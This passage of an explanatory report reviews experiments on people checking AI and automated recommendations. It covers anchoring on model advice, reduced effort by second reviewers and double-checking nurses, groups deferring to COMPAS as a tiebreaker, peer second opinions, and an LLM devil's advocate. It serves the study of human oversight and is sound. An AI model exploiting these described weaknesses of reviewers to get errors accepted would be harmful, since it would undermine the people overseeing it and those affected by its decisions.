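Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice may also change which cases reach a second reviewer. The radiologists in Fogliato's study could ask for a colleague's opinion on a finding, and when they disagreed with the AI, those who had already committed to a diagnosis asked less often. AI advice can itself make people less willing to express doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports an experiment with 853 people, in which participants with no money at stake withheld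 judgement 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent of the time with it. If a benefit office relies on its officers to refer doubtful claims to the panel, the model's advice may lead them to refer fewer, even though the claims are just as doubtful.

Agudo and colleagues propose, but did not test, an arrangement in which a person judges first, an AI then gives a second opinion, and an outside auditor or committee settles any disagreement.

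### Anchoring, saved effort and misplaced trust

A reviewer can end up with the model's wrong answer in several ways, and each calls for a different remedy. *Anchoring* means starting from an answer and adjusting too little away from it, which can happen even to somebody who examines the evidence carefully. Researchers often measure the influence of advice by the share of the distance to it that a person moves:

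weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist estimates that 40 per cent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI suggests 60 per cent and the pathologist settles on 50, the weight given to the AI's figure is 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts made such estimates for 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's figure. In a statistical model of the results, the AI's figure had almost as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's own earlier one. Its influence grew when the experts were short of time.

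Averaging two independent and equally good estimates usually improves on both, so giving the advice a weight of 0.5 isn't always a mistake. It becomes one when the advice is bad and the reviewer could have known it. Rosbach and colleagues found that wrong advice overturned an initially correct assessment about 7 per cent of the time. The compromise verdicts in Agudo's experiments are also what anchoring would produce, whereas people who had simply stopped thinking would have pressed "confirm".

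Saved effort is a separate explanation, in which the reviewer searches less or avoids the extra work that disagreement brings. Beck's typing requirement is the clearest evidence, because the researchers changed only the work involved in rejecting a figure. The eye-tracking by Taib and colleagues offers weaker support. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers' fixations (pauses of the eye) fell from 0.47 to 0.44 a second. Over a 25-second reading, that is a drop of less than one fixation, which seems too little to explain a 32-percentage-point loss in sensitivity unless the missing fixation would often have landed on the cancer.

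A reviewer with misplaced trust looks at the evidence but gives the advice more credit than it deserves. The link between attitudes and accuracy in Beck's study fits this explanation. Misplaced trust could also explain why Dratsch's inexperienced readers were more likely than experienced ones to follow a suggestion that was too high, although they may also have had less knowledge with which to judge it. Dratsch's experiment can't separate the three mechanisms, because any of them could have led a radiologist to copy a wrong category.

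People do not seem to trust machines much more than they trust each other. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave participants almost identical predictions of students' test results, some from a statistical model and some from another person. Participants adjusted both kinds equally often, but made slightly smaller changes to the model's. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about as much when the researchers attributed it to an AI as when they attributed it to a human expert. If that holds generally, a second reviewer who reads the first reviewer's verdict runs much the same risk of being misled as a first reviewer who reads the model's recommendation.

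Sánchez also reports a trial of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received deliberately flawed suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the problem without removing it.

### What average accuracy conceals

Advice often makes reviewers better overall. Rosbach's pathologists were more accurate on average with the AI than without it. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients that tested a computer system for marking possible growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one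 adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8 per cent of patients with the system and 40.4 per cent without it.

Reviewers also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. In another trial in Sánchez's review, 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those who could consult the language model GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those who could not. The model alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the model poor questions.

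Sele and Chugunova's participants changed 63 per cent of the predictions they received and made them slightly worse on average, with a typical error of 18.0 percentile points instead of 17.4. They also intervened less often when a prediction was badly wrong (60 per cent of the time) than when it was closer to the truth (64 per cent). They had only the information that the model had used, so they had little way to tell which predictions were badly wrong.

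Average accuracy combines these effects, and the catch rate affects it only in proportion to the share of recommendations that are wrong, as in the break-even condition. When the model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, a fall of 40 percentage points in the catch rate lowers average accuracy by 4 points. When the model is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, the same fall lowers it by 0.4 of a point. The better the model, the harder it is to tell from average accuracy whether anyone is catching its mistakes.

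For example, a reviewer working alone might get 850 of 1,000 cases right, including 60 of the 100 that the model would get wrong. When shown the model's recommendations, the same reviewer might get 900 right, but only 20 of those 100. The model helps overall, because accuracy rises from 85 to 90 per cent, but the reviewer's accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong falls from 60 to 20 per cent.

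This also changes the second reviewer's job. Without the model, 150 wrong judgements would have reached the second stage, and the model would have made the same mistake in only 40 of them. With the model, 100 reach it, and in 80 of them the first reviewer and the model agree on the wrong answer. The second reviewer has fewer errors to find, but one who also sees the model's output will see two earlier opinions supporting most of those errors.

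## Does a second checker catch what the first one missed?

An organisation that worries about automation bias can put a second person beside the first. Skitka tested this in another experiment for NASA, using the same simulated flight instruments and kind of automated aid as before. The 144 students formed 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews. Each crew had six chances to make an omission error, when the aid failed to announce an event that needed a response. Each also had six chances to make a commission error, when the aid gave a wrong instruction, for example by reporting that a gauge was in the red zone when it was not. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

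On average, crews made 3.25 of the six possible commission errors and 1.85 of the six possible omission errors. A second crew member made no significant difference to either number.

If each student follows a wrong instruction 54 per cent of the time, two students who judge independently will both follow it only 29 per cent of the time. If either could stop the other, adding a second student should have cut the average from about 3.25 commission errors to about 1.8. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a drop that large, although it could easily have missed a drop of half an error. It provides much weaker evidence about whether a second person helps under particular conditions, because Skitka also varied the training, the screen display and the order of the trials, which left only about four crews for each combination.

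The co-pilots had little power to prevent errors. Only the pilot pressed the response buttons, while the co-pilot helped to watch the instruments and worked through 75 multiplication problems. A co-pilot who spotted a mistake had to get the pilot to act on it. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) point out in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that Skitka did not directly measure how carefully each person monitored. The co-pilots may have missed the errors or kept quiet about them, or the pilots may have relaxed because they had company. The two students also watched the instruments at the same time, so the experiment tested shared monitoring of a machine rather than a second reviewer's check of a finished judgement.

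Training reduced commission errors more than having a second crew member did. Crews that learned about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, made an average of 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 for crews with the normal training, which said only that they could verify the aid's instructions. Crews told that they must verify every instruction averaged 3.31, which was not a significant improvement, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect. None of these measures reduced omission errors. When the aid misses an event, it gives no instruction, so the crew has no cue to start checking.

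### Working less when somebody else is responsible too

Social loafing is one possible reason why the second student added so little. Bertović's (2016) dissertation on industrial inspection, *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, traces the idea to rope-pulling experiments that Ringelmann reported in 1913. Pairs pulled 7 per cent less than their combined potential, and groups of eight pulled 51 per cent less. In 1974 other researchers found that people also pulled less when they only believed that others were pulling with them, so poor coordination could not fully explain the drop.

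Cymek, Jahn and Manzey looked for the same effect in people who supervise automation. They had 36 participants run a simulated chemical plant, where one task was to check an automated controller's diagnoses against the raw readings. On average, participants who worked alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while those who thought a partner shared the task fully checked 85. Participants who thought they had a partner also checked slightly less as the session went on, whereas those working alone checked slightly more.

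Together, the two members of a pair checked 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than the 112 checked by one person alone. Two people who each checked as many diagnoses as a lone participant, and overlapped only by chance, would have covered about 137, so the pairs achieved about half of the possible gain. The study had only about nine pairs, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that a partner adds nothing. The controller never failed, so the experiment measured how often people checked and not how many errors they caught.

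In two experiments reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) had some participants monitor automation alone and others share the task with a partner. Those who shared it and expected the researchers to evaluate only the team made fewer checks and found 25 per cent fewer automation failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined the partners' results, the pairs did no better than individuals.

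This changed when the partners expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment. Each partner then monitored about as well as a person working alone, and together the pairs found more failures than individuals did. An earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel, 2013), also found that expecting individual feedback reduced social loafing. In both studies the feedback was due only after the task, so it could not have taught participants how to find failures. Expecting it must have made them try harder.

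A 25 per cent loss of effort does not always cancel the benefit of a partner. Suppose that somebody working alone finds a share s of the failures, and that each partner in a pair finds only three-quarters as many. If the partners' misses are independent, the pair finds

1 − (1 − 0.75s)²

If two loafing partners miss failures independently, together they still find more than a lone monitor would, unless the lone monitor would find at least 8/9 of them, or about 89 per cent. If a lone monitor would find half of the failures, the two partners would find 61 per cent. So social loafing of this size removes the whole benefit of a second checker only if individuals are already very good or if partners tend to miss the same failures. Loafing can do more harm in larger groups. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation by Sagan in which each added person makes everyone about 15 per cent less reliable.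 Crews of two or three are still more reliable than one person, but reliability then declines as the crew grows and eventually falls below that of one person.

According to the collective effort model, an influential theory that Bertović describes, people work harder on a shared task the more they expect their own effort to affect an outcome they value. Each member of the panel reviewing Dana Reyes's claim knows that the officer and two colleagues have read the same file. The more a member trusts those three, the less useful it seems to phone Reyes's supposed employer.

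### Following a colleague or a robot

In the experiments so far, people monitored side by side, but in a two-stage review the second person starts after the first has finished. Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied this order in an experiment that *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) summarises. Two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other, and the second could see how well the first was doing. When the first person's work was almost free of errors, the second made fewer checks over time and so missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone.

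This is direct evidence about the link between the first and second reviewer, and it suggests that improving the first can make the second worse. A second reviewer who sees fifty sound judgements in a row has good reason to expect the fifty-first to be sound too. Hiding the first reviewer's judgements would keep the second from seeing that record, although the second might still know the first one's reputation.

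A partner's reputation for reliability can affect a reviewer's accuracy even when the two have no contact. Bertović describes an experiment by Conte and Jacobs (1997) in which students looked for 12 errors in academic transcripts. The students made more mistakes when they believed they were sharing the work with a highly reliable partner than when they worked alone or with a less reliable one. The supposed partner could be a fellow student, a member of staff or a computer.

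*Lean back or lean in?* tested whether people also loaf when they follow a machine. Forty-two students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the rest inspected boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The robot's marks were complete for the first 240 images, but it missed five defects in the last 80. Students who followed the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students who worked alone.

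The two groups appeared to put in the same effort. The students had to move a small window across each blurred image to see it clearly, so the researchers could record what they looked at. Both groups uncovered about 90 per cent of each board and spent similar amounts of time on it. The researchers suggest that the students who checked boards after the robot were "looking but not seeing". If so, an organisation cannot detect this problem by measuring how long reviewers keep a file open.

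There are other explanations. The students who worked alone were better practised, because they had spent three-quarters of the session finding defects themselves while the robot marked every defect for the others. Unmarked defects were also much rarer for the students who followed the robot, and people tend to miss things they seldom see. The result is also statistically weak, because a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time on a two-sided test.

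A second reviewer who tries just as hard as the first may still miss a larger share of the errors, because errors are rarer at the second stage. In the invented 1,000 cases, only 40 of the model's 100 mistakes reach the second reviewer.

### Better results from a second person

Second inspectors improved on the report they received in a study by Bertović, who had expected them to put in less effort. The 55 participants, most of them trainees in industrial inspection, checked a colleague's analysis of 20 ultrasound images of copper canisters for nuclear waste. Bertović had prepared the report with 13 deliberate errors: three missing defects, eight defects with the wrong size and two that did not exist. The participants' results had fewer missed defects and false alarms than the report, but as many sizing errors.

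Some participants had learned that the colleague was highly experienced, but this did not affect their performance. The report was so poor that they had little reason to believe it. Most participants rated their own work above the colleague's, and Bertović suggests that they worked harder to make up for a weak partner, an effect called *social compensation*. This would fit Cymek and Manzey's results, in which second checkers put in less effort after seeing nearly perfect work.

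However, a participant only had to correct one error and add none to improve on a bad report. Bertović had no group that inspected the same images without a report, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing the colleague's findings helped or hindered the participants. It does show that second reviewers caught some errors, but an organisation needs to know more than that before paying for them.

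In the experiment without a report, Bertović tested whether first inspectors relax when they expect someone else to check their work. Twenty-nine participants analysed the images twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing that a second inspector would follow. They found and measured the defects equally well both times, but some may have realised that they were repeating the same task.

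In practice, second inspections are often weaker than in these experiments. Practitioners told Bertović that a supervisor acting as the second inspector usually checks only the reporting sheet. Bertović also cites a 1986 survey in which 66 per cent of inspectors thought they were unlikely to find a defect that an earlier inspector had missed.

Loafing cannot occur if people don't know that they have a partner, as in two experiments by Corbett and Munneke described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy*. In one, 16 people with no experience of security screening looked at groups of nine objects for half a second and judged whether a target was present. In the other, 18 people learned to recognise tumours on mammograms and then judged two sets of 400 scans. Tumours appeared in 5 per cent of the first set and 50 per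 cent of the second.

The researchers then averaged the participants' answers in pairs. The paired judgements detected more targets than individual ones in both experiments and raised fewer false alarms in the security task. The improvement held for both sets of mammograms, so it did not depend on tumours being common.

These results suggest that a second person can supply new information. But neither participant checked the other's work or could overrule it. The participants were novices, and the researchers could combine their judgements only because both had looked at every image. To get the same effect, a benefit office would have to pay a second officer to read every flagged claim without seeing the first officer's verdict. It would then have to decide how to combine the two verdicts.

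### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. This practice provides evidence from ordinary work, but only about the two human stages, because no model takes part. The opinion article *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study that followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave more than 5,100 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70 per cent of the doses, but only 1 per cent of those doses received one. In an independent double check, each nurse checks every step without help from the other.

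In 93 per cent of cases, the nurses carried out a "primed" check, in which one nurse told the other information such as the name of the drug before or during the check. The second nurse could then look for confirmation instead of working out the answer from the prescription.

Where policy required a double check, the team found 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses completed one and 71 when they did not. The comparison is imprecise because only 231 of these doses lacked a complete double check. After adjustment for other factors, the results are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error to an increase of about a fifth. Still, the team detected no benefit from a check that took more than six minutes of the second nurse's time.

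Voluntary checks looked better. When policy left the decision to the nurses, they asked for a second check on about a quarter of doses. The error rate was 29 per 100 doses with the check and 37 without it. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, possibly because they were unsure about something. A colleague may look harder when asked a real question than when completing a routine. But the nurses chose which doses to have checked, so those doses may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

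Westbrook's team then tested independent double checks in a randomised simulation. Eighty-two nurses prepared medicines that contained planted errors, and each nurse used both single checking and independent double checking. They detected 66 per cent of the errors with single checking and 78 per cent with independent double checking. If two nurses each caught 66 per cent and their misses were independent, together they would catch 89 per cent. The second person added about half of the predicted gain, as in the simulated chemical plant.

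The benefit came entirely from experienced nurses, whose detection rate rose from 63 per cent with single checks to 83 per cent with double checks. For nurses with less than five years' experience, the rate was 73 per cent with single checks and 67 per cent with double checks, a difference that could be due to chance. These nurses also detected 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair, which contradicts Bertović's finding that first inspectors don't relax. In a two-stage review, a second reviewer who corrects many errors may therefore only be making up for a first reviewer who has become less careful.

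Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. The article cites a study by Konwinski and colleagues (2024) of a children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double checks for high-risk medicines. Errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 children. One would expect this result if most of the abandoned checks had been primed. The simulation gives a reason to keep independent checks by experienced nurses, at least for the most dangerous medicines. However, each set of medicines took about five minutes longer, and nurses told Westbrook's team that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

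Other studies of medication checks have had mixed results. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) planted dosing errors in a simulated emergency. Seven of the 21 pairs of nurses who had to double-check found the errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs assigned to single checks. The second check helped, but two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that double checks reduce errors. Only one of the three good-quality studies showed a significant association between double checks and fewer errors.

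*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why hospitals struggle to make the checks independent. Nurses face interruptions and heavy workloads, and often no second nurse is free. Junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. Some nurses deliberately skip the check when they trust a colleague's accuracy. This last habit resembles the behaviour of Cymek and Manzey's second checkers, but it occurs on hospital wards with real patients.

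Evidence from other industries also favours independent checks over shared ones, but it does not settle whether two people are better than one. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to find misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who collaborated. Participants also did better when they only had to match two pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine them. The study compared two kinds of pair, so it cannot show how either would compare with a single checker. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, 2023), an earlier review of high-risk industries outside healthcare, found no demonstrated advantage for two people.

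### From simple alarms to current AI

Skitka's automated aid was far simpler than a current AI model. It reported events that anyone could verify by looking at a gauge, and participants knew that the gauges never failed. People reviewing a model's recommendation, such as the panel in Reyes's case, often have nothing that reliable to check it against.

The older experiments therefore provide evidence mainly about errors that people could have caught if they had looked. Individual feedback can help with those errors because it gives people a reason to look. It would help much less with the accounting errors in the crowdwork study, which most people could not recognise even with money at stake. Current models can also give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer, and both reviewers may read it. Skitka's aid gave only a short instruction, so the experiment cannot show whether a persuasive explanation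 would make a second person more or less useful.

An organisation also cannot use the error rates from these experiments to predict its own. Skitka included many failures in a short session, and most participants in the experiments were students with little at stake. A claims officer who reviews a model's output for years will either learn when it tends to fail or stop expecting it to fail.

The effect of sharing responsibility is more likely to carry over, because it does not depend on the technology. The less experienced nurses in Westbrook's simulation loafed without any automation. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams* that people can loaf in a similar way when working with an AI system, following its recommendations because they are reluctant to analyse them. Skitka's earlier experiment with lone students gives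 this some support, since those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors of both kinds. If the first reviewer relies on the model in this way and the second relies on the first, a recommendation may be checked very little even though two people have signed it off.

None of these studies had a second reviewer check a first reviewer's judgement of a real AI model's recommendation. The closest evidence suggests that second reviewers could check less as models improve. When a model is nearly always right, a first reviewer who accepts its recommendations will be nearly always right too, and that kind of record led Cymek and Manzey's second checkers to check less.

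## Do peers' opinions and group discussion reduce reliance on the model?

The benefit office in the invented case could have the officer and the panel discuss each claim together, or show each officer a colleague's opinion of it. A colleague who doubts the model may prompt an officer to look again at the payroll record. Researchers have tested both arrangements with predictions from real models. Nobody in these experiments audits a finished judgement, so the evidence is mostly about how the model affects the people who review its recommendations first.

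### Groups follow the model more often

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 online workers in the United States to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age, race and earlier offences. They also saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that many American states have used to score the risk of reoffending. Ninety-three participants worked alone. The others formed 92 groups, 49 of three people and 43 of two, and discussed each case in an online chat until they agreed.

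All participants first practised on eight cases and learned the outcomes, so they saw that COMPAS was wrong on three of them. They then judged six more cases and earned a $0.40 bonus for each correct answer.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected COMPAS when it was right | 37% | 24% |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the other two differences are statistically significant. Groups had a catch rate of 32 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for individuals. Groups deferred more to COMPAS both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out because COMPAS was right on only 56.7 per cent of the cases in the pool. A person who always followed COMPAS would have been about as accurate as the groups.

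Groups were right 13 percentage points more often than individuals when COMPAS was right, but 15 points less often when it was wrong. If those differences held for a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, groups would be about 10 points more accurate overall, even though they would accept more of the model's mistakes. Average accuracy would then hide the groups' greater tendency to follow the model, as it can with a single reviewer.

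The assignment was not perfectly random, because 22 of the 93 individuals had been meant for groups that failed to form. The task was also very hard for people without training. In a pilot without COMPAS, participants were right only 47.5 per cent of the time, so few groups can have included anyone who was reliably right. Specialists might do better, but probably not well enough to eliminate the problem. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When an AI's label was wrong, the tutors answered wrongly 66 per cent of the time and the online participants 75.5 per cent.

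### The model as starting point and tiebreaker

Groups may have deferred more because the software opened each chat with a message stating COMPAS's prediction. In the chat logs, many groups took that prediction as their starting point. One group's first message was "I agree with the machine prediction," and some groups discussed only whether the prediction was reasonable. Other groups examined the defendant's record first and cited COMPAS only to support a view they already held, and some never mentioned it.

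Individuals also saw the prediction at the start, so anchoring on it alone cannot explain the difference. Chiang and colleagues point out that discussion could strengthen anchoring if every member starts from the same prediction, or weaken it if members hear opposing views.

The model can break ties only when people decide in a group. In one chat about a man who had stolen a car, one member thought he might reoffend but was unsure, and another thought he would not. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The unsure member then offered to go along with the others.

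A confident objection could instead lead a group to overrule the model. When COMPAS predicted that a defendant with one earlier offence would reoffend, a member of another group objected that the earlier offence was a juvenile one, and the other two members agreed to overrule the prediction. Chiang and colleagues conjecture that groups defer when their members hold weak and conflicting opinions, and overrule the model when somebody disagrees strongly. Confidence ratings fit this idea, since group members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5 on average after correctly overruling COMPAS, compared with 3.81 for individuals.

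The researchers did not report how often COMPAS broke a tie, but a rough calculation shows that this could account for most of the difference. Suppose that each member accepts wrong advice 53 per cent of the time, as individuals did, and that members judge independently. If groups of three go with the majority, they accept wrong advice about 54 per cent of the time. If pairs go with the model whenever they disagree, they reject wrong advice only when both members reject it, so they accept it with probability

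1 − 0.47² ≈ 0.78

For the actual mixture of pairs and groups of three, this calculation predicts that groups accept 65 per cent of wrong advice and reject 23 per cent of right advice. The observed figures were 68 and 24 per cent. The match may be partly luck, because members who read the same facts do not judge independently, and groups of three also sometimes used the model as a tiebreaker. But the calculation shows that a group can defer to a model more than a lone reviewer would, even if none of its members trusts the model more. An organisation could avoid this by settling disagreements some other way, such as by a vote among an odd number of people.

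A pair of people who use the model to break ties is in effect a committee of three in which the model has a vote. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested the same voting rule with people who had not seen the AI's answer. One person and the AI judge a case separately, and a second person decides if the two disagree, which is arbitration with the AI as one of the two readers. The study simulated this procedure by recombining judgements by 1,229 people from ten earlier datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos.

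This procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than having one person decide after seeing the AI's advice. It was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The gains outweighed the losses because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time.

The losses arose because people often make the same mistakes as the AI even without seeing its answer. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the second person sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time if it was right, but also 53 per cent of the time if it was wrong. People who received the AI's advice were more likely to keep their own opinion. When the advice contradicted that opinion, they adopted it only 34 per cent of the time if it was right, and rejected it 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. An organisation may therefore prefer the arbitration procedure if it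 wants the fewest errors overall, but perhaps not if it mainly wants protection from the AI's errors. The procedure also needs people who are competent at the task. It did worse than advice with an explanation in three comparisons, all on a task where people working alone were right only 51 per cent of the time.

### Did groups treat Black and White defendants more equally?

In the pool of cases that Chiang and colleagues used, COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending for 44 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 11 per cent of the White defendants who did not. Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, so one might expect their decisions to have been less fair.

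Groups were fairer than individuals on one measure, the gap in accuracy between Black and White defendants. Individuals judged 48.4 per cent of Black defendants correctly, 14 percentage points less than for White defendants. Groups judged 56.9 per cent of Black defendants and 58.7 per cent of White defendants correctly, a gap of 1.8 points. The gap narrowed mostly because groups made better predictions about Black defendants, but also because they did almost 4 points worse than individuals on White defendants.

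The researchers found no significant difference between individuals and groups on six other measures. Both predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for White defendants, by 9 points among individuals and 8 among groups. The other measures included how they judged pairs of defendants who were identical except for race, how much race affected their willingness to follow COMPAS, and the gaps between Black and White defendants in the two kinds of wrong prediction.

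Groups' smaller accuracy gap between Black and White defendants is weak evidence that discussion makes decisions fairer. If discussion had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time, and the researchers did not adjust this result for the number of measures they tested. Adjusting for only the three they treated as most important would have made it non-significant. Equal accuracy can also come with unequal harm, if most errors about one race are false alarms and most about the other are missed reoffenders. Among defendants who did not reoffend, groups wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for White ones, by 12 percentage points. The gap was 19 points for individuals, but the difference between the two gaps was not significant.

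Having members who think differently did not clearly help either. Chiang and colleagues identified 13 groups whose members had differed sharply in how race and the seriousness of the charge affected their earlier predictions. These groups followed COMPAS 60 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the rest, but they were not significantly more accurate. They also tended to rate a Black defendant as less likely to reoffend than a defendant who was identical except for race, while the other groups rated the two about equally. Because there were only 13 such groups, the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from these results.

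### A second opinion on every case

A reviewer can also see a colleague's opinion without discussing it. In three experiments reported in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), online workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. They all saw an AI model's answer for each review, and 15 of the 20 answers were right.

The first experiment had 428 participants. Some saw only the model's answer, while others also saw the opinion of a peer who had judged the same review earlier without the model's help. The researchers used peers who had agreed with the model on about 77, 50 or 30 per cent of the reviews, to test whether the amount of disagreement mattered.

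Second opinions made participants less likely to follow the model when it was wrong and also when it was right. Both effects tended to be larger with peers who disagreed with the model more often. Accuracy did not change significantly. With the peers who agreed with the model most often, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. The model gave five wrong answers and 15 right ones, so participants corrected an average of about 0.6 more of its mistakes and rejected about 0.9 more of its correct answers.

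At those rates, a second opinion improves accuracy only if the model is right less than about 66 per cent of the time. Lu and colleagues likewise suggest that second opinions become more likely to do harm as the model becomes more accurate.

The peers' disagreements were poor evidence that the model was wrong. In 20 reviews, a peer from the set that agreed most often with the model disagreed with it about five times and was right in only two of those cases. A peer from the set that agreed least often disagreed 14 times and was right in about four. Participants saw the peer's answer but not the reasons for it, so they had little to help them tell a useful objection from a mistake.

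Participants who saw a peer's opinion followed the model's wrong recommendations less often than people who saw no second opinion, even when the peer had given the same wrong answer. Lu and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the rate of disagreement to judge how reliable the model was in general, without examining each review closely.

The time participants spent supports this interpretation. They took about 5 to 8 seconds per task on average, although each review was nearly 300 words long, so most of them cannot have read the reviews properly. A second opinion may work quite differently for an officer who has read the file, but an officer with a long queue of claims may also be tempted to compare the two opinions instead of reading the evidence.

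The second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the source of the second opinion mattered. The researchers told some participants that the second opinions came from another worker, and told others that the same opinions came from another AI model. The label made no significant difference to how much participants relied on the main model. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes suggestive evidence from another experiment that people changed their beliefs by similar amounts whether the researchers labelled advice as human or AI.

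Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw second opinions. One group saw opinions labelled as AI, from peers who often agreed with the model. The other saw opinions labelled as human, from peers who rarely agreed with it. Nothing obvious connects the two groups, so it would be unwise to base a theory on these results, but they are another reason not to assume that a second opinion will improve decisions.

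The experiment does not establish that an organisation can replace the colleague with a cheaper second model, because people had written all the supposed AI opinions. A real second model might make many of the same mistakes as the main one. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave people advice from one, three or five AIs. On two tasks, about income and dating, people made more accurate decisions with three AIs than with one, but five brought no further improvement.

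### Second opinions on request

Second opinions that people hadn't asked for did most of their harm when the model was right, so Lu and colleagues let people decide when to see one. Their third experiment had 336 participants in three groups, two of which could click a button to see a peer's opinion. If people can sense when the model is wrong, they should ask for one mainly in those cases.

Across all participants, those who had a button to see a second opinion rejected more of the model's correct answers than those without it, and did not accept significantly fewer wrong ones. More than 60 per cent of those with the button never pressed it, so some of the extra rejections may have come from people who saw no second opinion, perhaps because having the button made them think the model needed checking.

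The result looked better for the 31 people who had asked at least once for an opinion from the peers who usually agreed with the model. The researchers compared each of them with a person of similar age, education and other characteristics who had no button to request opinions. The 31 followed the model's wrong answers 47 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for their matches, and did not reject significantly more correct answers. Their accuracy was 73 per cent, not significantly different from their matches' 69 per cent. The 44 people who asked peers who usually disagreed with the model also followed wrong answers less often, but they rejected correct answers more often.

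Lu and colleagues give two reasons why asking for peers' opinions may help. First, people who asked at least once did so slightly more often when the model was wrong (51 per cent of the time) than when it was right (47 per cent), at least with peers who usually agreed with the model. Second, those peers seldom contradicted a correct answer, so they misled fewer people. The first reason seems weak, because a gap of 4 points means people could barely tell when they needed help.

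It is also possible that people who ask for opinions are more careful to begin with. The researchers matched participants on characteristics such as education and performance on a short reasoning test, but not on how willing they were to question an AI. The hospital study had the same problem, because the nurses chose which doses to have checked. A better test would randomly withhold the second opinion from some of the people who ask for one.

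A program could instead choose which extra advice to show. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4 explain how each fact about a person might support another model's prediction of that person's income or risk of reoffending. Showing people all of these explanations, whether together or one at a time, did not significantly improve their accuracy. When a program selected explanations by predicting how each would affect the person's decision, people became more accurate and followed fewer wrong predictions. The researchers had told GPT-4 to justify the prediction, so it was not an independent second reviewer.

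### Adding a devil's advocate

If groups defer to a model because nobody objects strongly enough, an organisation can appoint a *devil's advocate*, who argues against the prevailing view to test it. People often play this role unconvincingly because they do not believe what they are saying and may worry about annoying their colleagues. A language model in this role would not have the second problem, because it has no standing in the group to lose.

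Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested this with 350 people in 120 groups. As in the COMPAS experiment, participants used a model to help predict whether defendants would reoffend. The researchers had left Black defendants with few earlier offences out of the model's training data, so it was right on only 37.5 per cent of such cases in the experiment, compared with 62.5 per cent of the others. Group members each recorded a prediction before seeing the model's, then discussed the case and took a majority vote.

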